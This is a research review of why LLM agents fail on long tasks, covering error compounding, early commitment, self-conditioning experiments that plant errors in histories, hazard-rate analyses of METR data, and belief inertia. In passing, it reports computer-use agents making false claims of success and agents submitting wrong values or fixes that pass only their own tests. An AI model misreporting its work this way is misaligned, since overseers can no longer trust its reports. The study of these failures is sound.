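Annotators who know that a run failed can point to a turning point that nobody could have recognised at the time. To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of 600 runs, half of them successful, and asked whether each run had already locked in. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in.

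This outside reader had done none of the work and still missed most of the failures. Agents may therefore miss their own failures as much because there are no visible signs as because they trust themselves. The requirements helped most with errors that look harmless in isolation, raising the share caught from 15% to 32% for false premises and from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tried to keep hindsight out of the labels. Their annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point and, in their judgment, led away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition seems to let some hindsight back in. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

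On SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, they often missed their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed them. On Terminal-Bench, they noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck, so noticing a mistake was not enough to recover from it. A labelled step may not have caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tests this by continuing runs from successive steps.

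### Opening moves and plans

If decisive errors come as early as step 7, an agent's first moves should matter. *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of +0.68 on a scale from −1 to +1. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78), and those that spent more of the run testing solved more (+0.50).

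These correlations compare whole agents, which differ in many ways besides how they start a task. Claude 3 Opus edited straight away and solved 15% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 took about nine steps before editing and solved nearly 80%. The newer model may both explore first and write better fixes, without one causing the other. An agent built on the Doubao model solved 78.5% with almost no testing.

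An agent's opening steps also varied little from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold made its first edit at about step 9.5 whether the task needed a small change or a large one. Agents seem to follow a fixed routine, although they can't know the size of the correct fix in advance.

Twelve of the tasks needed at most ten changed lines in one file, but no agent solved any of them. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten cases it misjudged where or how broadly to change the code. One bug in matplotlib, a plotting library, doubled a figure's resolution on some Macs each time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent understood the doubling and tried to stop it in four files that handle display, but the maintainers fixed it with three lines that restore the original value before saving. Wrong fixes like the agent's passed the agents' own tests, so the agents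 had little reason to reconsider. In another of the twelve tasks, the agent had the right fix and abandoned it.

Web agents also commit early. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of the same task and found that, for most agents, the first wrong step was usually opening the wrong item's page. The two stronger agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely forgot to search but could still commit before fully inspecting the results.

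Agents can also fail with a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of 104 tasks on live websites even when it was given plans based on experts' annotations. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. When a subgoal kept failing, the scaffold had the model replan once, and its success rate rose substantially, even though the new plans resembled the experts' plans less. The model had seen the site by then, but not when it wrote its first plan. The scaffold chose when to replan, so the result does not show that the agent would have reconsidered unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another small model in the study, gained little from replanning.

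### Blocked tools with a way round

The 327 retail tasks in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) require an agent to search among 1,665 tools and make at least five calls, each depending on information from earlier ones. In the blocked condition, the environment replaces some of the needed tools with faulty or misleading ones but always leaves at least one working route. The agent therefore always has another way to succeed, which is often unclear in an ordinary run.

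GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without blocks, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. The most harmful blocks were silent, as in the GPT-5 run with the missing repository. A tool might return an error message or a nonsensical value, such as "tuna" for a refund's status. Agents never used an error message as input to a later call, but they used a nonsensical value in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. Because a tool supplied these values, the agents seem to have failed to check them rather than deferred to their own earlier work.

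Even without blocks, most failures came after some progress. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent obtained something useful, then made an unproductive call and never progressed again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent progressed again after such a call in only 3.0% of failures. Recovery may be more common than this, because agents that recovered fully count among the successes. The agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78.0% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, but it tended to choose from its most recent search results instead.

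Once stuck, the models behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, although the prompt told it that every task had a solution.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 90.8%.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash submitted a wrong value in 58.8%.

If training to finish tasks is the explanation, its effect has varied across models. Lack of persistence was not the agents' main problem either, because most models gained less than five percentage points when Liu and colleagues told them to keep exploring each time they tried to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per run.

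### Has crude repetition declined?

Older agents often failed in a simpler way, by repeating something that wasn't working, such as a failing command, and trying nothing else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) categorises failed runs by two OpenAI models, using work done at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This kind of repetition accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. Premature abandonment, which includes submitting an answer without checking it, rose from 8 failures to 16.

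Kwa and colleagues caution that o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The scaffolds also differed. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, while o1 generated six, three of them deliberately without following its plan, and its scaffold ran the highest-scoring one. That design alone could reduce repetition.

Agents that operate graphical interfaces still get stuck in loops. *CANDID* (2026) reports that loops and false claims of success dominate the failures of computer-use agents small enough to run locally. In Aghzal and colleagues' web tasks, agents took the same action more than three times in 10.4% of failures. Some of these loops may come from poor control of the interface rather than a fixed belief. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on short tasks that each centred on one control. Average pass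 rates stayed below 60% for several controls, including sliders, that people operate in one or two steps. An agent that cannot place a slider accurately may well try the same movement until its budget runs out.

Literal repetition therefore seems to have become less common among agents that work through text commands, though the comparison is based on only 63 runs and two scaffolds. It is weak evidence about over-persistence in general, because METR has no separate category for an agent that keeps trying different repairs without changing its diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found that behaviour more harmful than repetition, but the models they studied have all since been superseded. Finding out whether it is also declining would require applying the same labels to the same tasks across successive generations of models, which none of these studies does.

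## How errors compound, and how unrepaired errors change the arithmetic

Annotated failures show when runs went wrong, but not how much of the damage comes from making errors and how much from leaving them unrepaired. Simple arithmetic helps separate the two, though the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

### When every step must be right

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting *p*ᵗ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

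*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a 50% chance of success (*s* = 0.5), an agent that gets 99% of its steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the pessimistic version of this argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token after another). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the formula above and drew a more hopeful conclusion. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task a model can complete ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. They offer the formula only as an illustration, because real agents can correct mistakes and their accuracy changes during a run.

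Errors may also be concentrated in a few steps. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) propose one error rate for the key tokens in a long text and a much lower one for the rest. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps. If an agent gets each of a task's five key decisions right 90% of the time and never fails at the other steps, it succeeds 59% of the time, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

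### Errors that bring more errors

The error rate can rise as a run goes on, for instance through the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave leading models repetitive work, such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. Accuracy fell faster than *p*ᵗ allows and collapsed around a certain length, which they call the accuracy cliff. Their formula for the chance of getting all *N* items right is

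exp(−β*N*αᴺ⁻¹),

where β is the model's basic error rate and α the factor by which errors accumulate. If α is 1, this is the same decay as *p*ᵗ. With invented values of β = 0.001 and α = 1.01, accuracy is 77% at 100 items and 0.3% at 300. Without accumulation it would be 90% and 74%.

Agents that use tools show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models tried 108 tasks three times each. Lee counted a tool as usual for a task if more than half of the successful runs on that task had used it. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool too. Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself. However, a single detour can take several calls, and an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake.

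Wang and colleagues cite comparable figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but that rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit. They caution that task difficulty may partly explain such differences, since a hard file can cause both the first failure and the next.

Errors that come from the same wrong premise fall in the same runs, so they spoil fewer runs than an equal number of independent errors, but each spoiled run has more wrong steps. Suppose an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong on average, and its task has 69 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes the task about half the time. If they all come from a false premise that it adopts at the start of one run in a hundred, it gets every step wrong in that run and succeeds in the other 99.

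Later steps that build on an error also make it harder to notice. An isolated mistake often conflicts with a later step, but steps that follow from the same premise agree with one another. In the sales report task, the summary, the notes file and three rewritten joins all rested on a single guess that the joins were the cause. An agent that reads them as separate findings will think it has plenty of support.

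### What repair changes

The following model of repair is an illustration with invented numbers. At each step, the agent is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability *e*, the error chance. If it is off track, it returns with probability *r*, the repair chance. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the share of time on track, *A*, satisfies *A* × *e* = (1 − *A*) × *r*, which gives

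*A* = *r* / (*r* + *e*).

The table compares two agents that both start on track and have an error chance of 0.01.

| Repair chance per step | Average time off track | On track after 5 steps | On track after 50 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 95% | 68% | 50% |

While on track, the two agents are equally likely to make an error, and a five-step test would show little difference between them. The second does badly on long tasks because its errors last. Deference to earlier work could have this effect. An agent that accepts the word "confirmed" in its own summary need not make more errors than before, but it is less likely to find the ones it has made. To get back to 95% without better repair, the second agent would need an error chance of 0.0005, a twentieth of its current one. The model does not show why *r*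 is low, and any of the three candidate explanations could lower it.

The formula no longer holds once some errors are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Wang and colleagues model these errors by adding a third state, which the agent can enter from the off-track state and never leave. In their illustration, the agent goes off track with probability 0.03 per step, and an off-track agent fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 per step. With no repair, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. With a repair chance of 0.25 per step, about 60% do. Repair greatly delays irreversible failure, but every run in this model still fails if it goes on long enough.

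The chance of repair is also unlikely to stay constant. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors in runs by agents that operate websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered without outside help from 54.8% of errors on a set of computer tasks called OSWorld and from 32.8% on a set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48.

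These figures do not fit a single repair chance. To produce a median of two steps, *r* would have to be about 0.3, and an agent with that chance would repair nearly every error within twenty steps. Yet 45% of the OSWorld errors remained when the run ended. Some runs probably ended too soon for a repair, but early endings would have to explain nearly all of the unrepaired errors. An error may become harder to repair as the agent builds on it. Some errors may also be harder to repair from the start. Typing a destination into the wrong box shows on the screen at once, while the decisive errors in the annotated coding runs often stayed hidden for many steps.

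Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every labelled error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repair rates also varied by model. On tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, though newer models have since replaced both.

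### Why step-by-step choice commits early

Some early choices are hard to repair because the agent has no procedure for going back. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this happens because an agent that reasons one step at a time takes the action that looks best at that step. It does so even if that action leads to a dead end and a less appealing one leads to the solution, and its later choices then start from there.

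They prove that whenever such an agent prefers one action to another, there is some task in which the preferred action earns no reward and the best path earns an arbitrarily large one. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths, does not remove the problem, because it ranks the paths by the same immediate scores and can discard the best one at the first step. In some of these tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path. All three results concern worst cases, and they don't show how often real tasks are built that way.

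Wang, Wu and colleagues had models answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each graph contained a path to the answer, and the same move always had the same result. They also constructed traps, first moves that score well immediately but lead to a poor part of the graph. They varied the method of choosing moves but kept the model the same, by default Llama 3.1 8B.

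| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The last column is an average over four models in two scaffolds, on questions that need several moves. Lookahead simulates a few moves before choosing one. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several futures, scores each whole path and uses those scores to revalue the first move. It then commits only to that move and plans again.

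Lookahead more than halved the rate of early traps and made recovery about four times as likely, though even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of first errors. Avoiding the trap seems to matter most. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when the researchers forced a trap. Oddly, beam search fell into traps more often than the simplest method but still answered more questions.

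Planning is much easier on these graphs than in most agents' work. The model could simulate a move without making it, and every move was predictable, whereas a coding agent often has to run a repair to learn what it does. The models were also old, and the strongest was GPT-4o. Newer models reason at length before they act and may compare possible futures while reasoning. One result in the paper hints at this. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, nearly matching FLARE's 77.8% and well above the 61.3% of a standard prompted agent.

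If the argument is right, an agent can commit early without giving its own work special weight, because its first move changes which options are available even if the agent doesn't trust the move or remember making it.

Lee's data on the timing of failure seem to conflict with this account. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task and found no significant difference in how closely the model kept to the usual tools through the first half of the run. The difference became significant only at the three-quarter mark. Lee concludes that failure builds up gradually rather than resulting from early branching.

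That conclusion is too strong. The measure records only which tools an agent used, so an agent that misreads the output of the right tool still appears to be on the path. The comparison also requires a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. It therefore excludes a model that adopts the same wrong plan and fails on all three attempts, and 65% of model-task pairs failed every time. Gradual drift may well explain why a capable agent is inconsistent, but early commitment to a wrong plan could still explain failures on tasks an agent never solves.

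### Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

Repair makes the chance of being on track level off in the two-state model as a task goes on, whereas self-conditioning makes accuracy fall faster and faster. Data on tasks of different lengths might therefore show which effect is stronger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's success rate. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

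*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard rate fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is the *p*ᵗ model with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

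The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data used a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter *k* lets the hazard change during a task. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if it is 1 and rises if it is above 1. *k* was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, these values mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute as it gets further into a task, and that this decline is stronger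 for humans.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of this kind cannot support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but the agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the others. The agent then succeeds on 73% of ten-minute tasks. From that figure, a single constant hazard would predict 28% success on forty-minute tasks, but the agent succeeds on 45%, because most of the successes come from the easier half. The curve flattens as if the hazard were falling, although it does not fall in any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

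Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks. For two runs to both succeed, they have to get past twice the total risk of a single run. One run faces that same doubled risk on a task that is twice as long if the hazard is constant, less than twice as long if the hazard rises, and more than twice as long if it falls. Ruiqi Zhao therefore estimated how much longer tasks must be before the success rate of one run drops to the rate at which two runs both succeed at the original length.

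No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the evidence points to a rising hazard. Their median estimate corresponds to tasks about 1.3 times as long, well short of double. The newer release gives a similar result for nine of ten frontier models, but for none when the analysis is limited to tasks whose length METR measured by timing people.

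The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. METR's data cannot test this because they never include the same task at several lengths. Long tasks may be harder for agents in ways that the time humans take does not capture. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily at most other lengths. An extra minute of human work therefore does not add the same risk of failure at every task length.

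The newest analysis removes the main evidence that agents become safer as they go, but it doesn't show that they become more error-prone. To settle the question, Ruiqi Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths, and planting errors along the way to separate self-conditioning from differences in difficulty and recovery.

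## Experiments that plant errors in an agent's history

Experimenters can separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of task difficulty by rewriting a model's history so that the model faces the same next step after few errors or many. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task so simple that neither bad planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure.

### A running sum with rewritten answers

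The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The user names one or more words in each turn, and the model adds their values to a running total that starts at zero. In the paper's example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39. The dictionary and all the earlier words stay in the context.

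In the main experiments, the user named one word per turn and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models did each operation almost perfectly on its own, both looking up values and adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

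A long history could lower a model's accuracy through its length or through the errors in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. When the history is error-free, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Comparing error-free and faulty histories at turn 100 keeps length the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the errors.

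Both causes contributed. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list them. Length affected larger models less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, so larger size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

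Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to predict likely text will continue a pattern of answers whether the answers are right or wrong. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, which may be why their size did not protect them from self-conditioning. This explanation does not require a model to value its own work. The experimenters wrote the false answers and presented them only as the model's own turns, never as someone else's, so the experiment cannot show whether it matters who appears to have written them.

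### The effect of thinking

Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, trains thinking models to reason at length before they answer. The Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim to solve the task instead of continuing the text in front of them. The models may also work on each turn more independently because the set-up deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning that the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers.

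Gemma 3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, without the Qwen3 models' special training, still made more errors after a faulty history. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context because they stopped reasoning altogether without it. The two groups of models therefore differed in both training and the deletion of earlier reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which of these protects the Qwen3 models. Many agent scaffolds keep the model's reasoning in the context, and if deletion provides the protection, those agents may not have it.

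Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total in every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, but this did not solve the problem either. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often overthought the check and made arithmetic mistakes during the recalculation. Limiting the history to the most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task does not depend on older information.

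### Signs of the effect outside the running sum

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that need research and tools) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

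These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running sum, because nobody changed the histories to see whether the agents would have done better. The categories are also broad. One covers agents that notice a failure but blame the wrong cause because of something they wrote earlier. Such an agent may be reasoning correctly from a false diagnosis and making no new mistakes.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed real histories and included newer models. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069, and it was 0.068 when they repeated the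 word to match the length of the original reply, so the gain did not come from a shorter context.

Larger gains and losses may cancel out in the small average, since the replacement deletes useful work as well as mistakes. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these gains may be luck, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and all of them had originally gone badly. Still, the results suggest that harm from a model's own history is often limited to particular replies.

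### Separating three parts of a long task

The running sum gives one score for several abilities. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored them separately in a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking off, in 20 runs on each of two machines, and kept the model's answers in its history.

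The three abilities did not decline together:

- **Duplicate recognition** got worse. On the first machine, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.
- **Local processing**, meaning the code and the sum, had a roughly stable error rate, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise.
- **The counter** was never wrong in 16,000 steps.

The decline in duplicate recognition has causes other than self-conditioning. Repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in a run, and the model missed these more often. Misses did not become more common for codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. The model also began to report new codes as duplicates. On the first machine, it did this once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second half. When Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, errors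 still rose late in the runs, so the rise does not depend on earlier errors in the history. That check is based on only five late errors per machine.

Serval then planted an error in the counter at about step 100 by changing the number in the model's last answer to ten more than the true count. Sixteen to twenty steps later, the counter was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs. In a second set of runs, a line stating the last correct count appeared before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

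This confirms that a false value in the history can determine what a model writes much later. But the effect differs from the one in the running sum, because the model did not get worse at counting. It still added one correctly each time after the planted error. Its instructions were also to carry the count forward, so continuing from the last number was reasonable.

Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every message, which led to counter errors in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. No errors occurred when the correct count also appeared before each message. Giving the model the count only once, just after its first error, was less reliable. Of the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge the result, five never recovered, one recovered briefly, four recovered and later relapsed, and four stayed correct.

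The model did not always favour its own work, since the repeated reminder came from outside and overrode the model's own number every time. However, the reminder was also closer to the new answer than the model's last count was, and it described its number as the last valid one. Moving the reminder or changing its stated source would show which of these features mattered. The results come from one small model with thinking off, and a counter much simpler than most things an agent has to remember.

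### Belief inertia

In the ledger, the model had to count past records to discover its number was wrong. Agents can also keep a false belief when the latest observation directly contradicts it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, call this belief inertia. In their example, an agent in a simulated household sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches elsewhere.

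Researchers collected 100 cases from ALFWorld in which an agent's next piece of reasoning did not reflect what it had just observed. The agents used small Qwen models, trained either on expert examples or by reinforcement learning. To find out what an agent believed at a given point, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box. They then compared the model's logits for "yes" and "no" instead of having it write an answer. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities.

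Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history contains. The researchers therefore asked each question without any history and subtracted the result:

*A* = *y* × [(*ℓ*yes − *ℓ*no) − (*b*yes − *b*no)].

Here *ℓ* is a score with the history, *b* is the score without it, and *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. *A* is positive when the history moves the model towards the truth and negative when it moves the model away. Suppose the true answer is yes, and "yes" leads "no" by 1 point with the history and by 3 points without it. Then *A* is −2, although the model would still answer "yes", because *A* measures the history's influence rather than the model's answer. In a separate check on 100 cases, the probe's answer agreed with the agent's next written thought more than 90% of the time.

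Wang, Leong and colleagues asked each question at three points. Before the action that led to the ignored observation, the average belief was close to neutral. After the agent had chosen the action, but before it saw the result, it held a strong false belief. Once the observation arrived, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but remained false. The agent seems to have formed an expectation about its action and kept believing it despite the result.

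The researchers had selected cases in which the agent ignored the observation, so the final belief was unsurprisingly still wrong. The timing is more informative because it suggests that the false belief appeared with the agent's own action, not earlier in the run. A long context does not explain the failure either, since 95% of the cases still showed it when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns.

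They also added a description of the true state of the household to the end of the history. The measured belief then became correct, and the agents completed clearly more tasks. This suggests the agents could have done the rest of the task if they had taken in the observation. But the description may have contained more information than the observation, so correcting that one belief may not account for all of the improvement.

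These agents reasoned before they acted, so reasoning does not guarantee that an agent will use what it has just seen. More reflection may not help much either. With the larger DeepSeek V3.2, Wang, Leong and colleagues compared repeated reflection with a routine in which the agent writes down what it expected, checks this against what it observed and updates its account of the situation. Agents succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with the routine and 46.3% with repeated reflection, which used more tokens. The difference is small, but it suggests that what an agent compares may matter more than how long it reasons.

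### A raised error rate and an adopted belief

A history full of wrong answers did not affect the thinking models in the running-sum task, but the annotated coding runs showed that agents that reason at length still build on false premises. These findings are compatible if they describe different faults. The running-sum result concerns whether a model makes new mistakes more often, while the coding runs show agents accepting a false statement as a starting point, from which every later step may follow correctly.

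Suppose the correct running total is 40, the history gives it as 50, and the next word is worth 7. The model might give any of three answers.

| Answer | How the model reached it | Correct change from the previous answer? | Correct total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Accepted the false total and added 7 | Yes | No |
| 47 | Recalculated from the words | No | Yes |
| 59 | Accepted the false total and made a new mistake | No | No |

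Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy as the share of turns in which the model changes its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. An answer of 57 therefore counts as a success, because the score reflects new mistakes but not whether the model accepted a false total. The model in Serval's ledger would also score perfectly after the planted error, even though every count would be ten too high.

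This leaves some doubt about what the thinking models did. Their reasoning didn't mention earlier answers, which suggests that they recalculated the total and would answer 47. But the definition, taken literally, counts 47 as wrong, and the models scored well. Perhaps the scoring worked differently in practice, or the models used the previous total without mentioning it. Either way, the result is good evidence that thinking prevents additional mistakes, but weaker evidence that it stops a model from relying on a false starting point.

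Recovering from an error is also unusually easy in the running-sum task, because the context contains everything needed to find the true total and the required calculation is clear. In real work, the agent might have to reopen a file to find the evidence, or compaction may have removed it. In the sales report task, a thinking agent that reads "confirmed" in its summary can reason carefully about which join to repair next without ever checking the database again.

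Errors of this kind are common in long data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. In the largest group of these, the agent's work on the current turn was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in which agents patch individual steps and never recheck the assumption behind them.

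A model's false belief can also be hard to detect from outside. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three older models 100-turn tasks such as tracking stock in warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The coherence of the models' reasoning stayed much higher than the accuracy of their answers. A model that reasoned soundly from a wrong stock figure would produce this pattern, but Şenol did not test whether this was the cause.

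Whether thinking helps models recover from mistakes depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on problems requiring step-by-step calculation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall (58.4% against 54.1%).

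A long context may also weaken the protection. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the prompt led reasoning models to check their own work less often and less effectively. Telling the models to check everything again improved their answers, but it helped less when the extra material was present. Models may therefore check their work least during long agent runs, when old premises most need checking.

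*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated agents' beliefs from the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned. After reasoning, the agents' actions fitted their estimated beliefs better, but the beliefs were less certain. Acting more consistently on a belief does not help if the belief is wrong.

### An experiment that would test both

None of these studies measures both whether planted errors raise an agent's error rate and whether the agent accepts them as true in the same realistic task. Serval came closest by planting a false value and scoring several abilities, but it kept thinking off and used one simple action repeated throughout. An earlier version of Sinha and colleagues' paper named self-conditioning across varied actions as future work.

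A suitable experiment could use software repairs like the one in the sales report task. The researchers would stop each run at the same point and continue it from one of three histories of equal length. The first would contain no errors. The second would contain several mistakes unrelated to the cause of the fault, such as mistyped commands and a wrong calculation in another file. The third would contain a single false diagnosis and otherwise correct work. The researchers would test each history with thinking on and with thinking off.

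The researchers would then check whether each later step follows from what the agent has written, and whether it is right given the true cause. If the agent is self-conditioning, the unrelated mistakes should lead to more steps that don't follow from what it has written, and thinking should remove most of this increase. If the agent has adopted a false belief, most steps after the false diagnosis should follow from what it has written but be wrong given the true cause. If thinking removes the increase in new mistakes but the agent keeps repairing joins, the two faults are separate.

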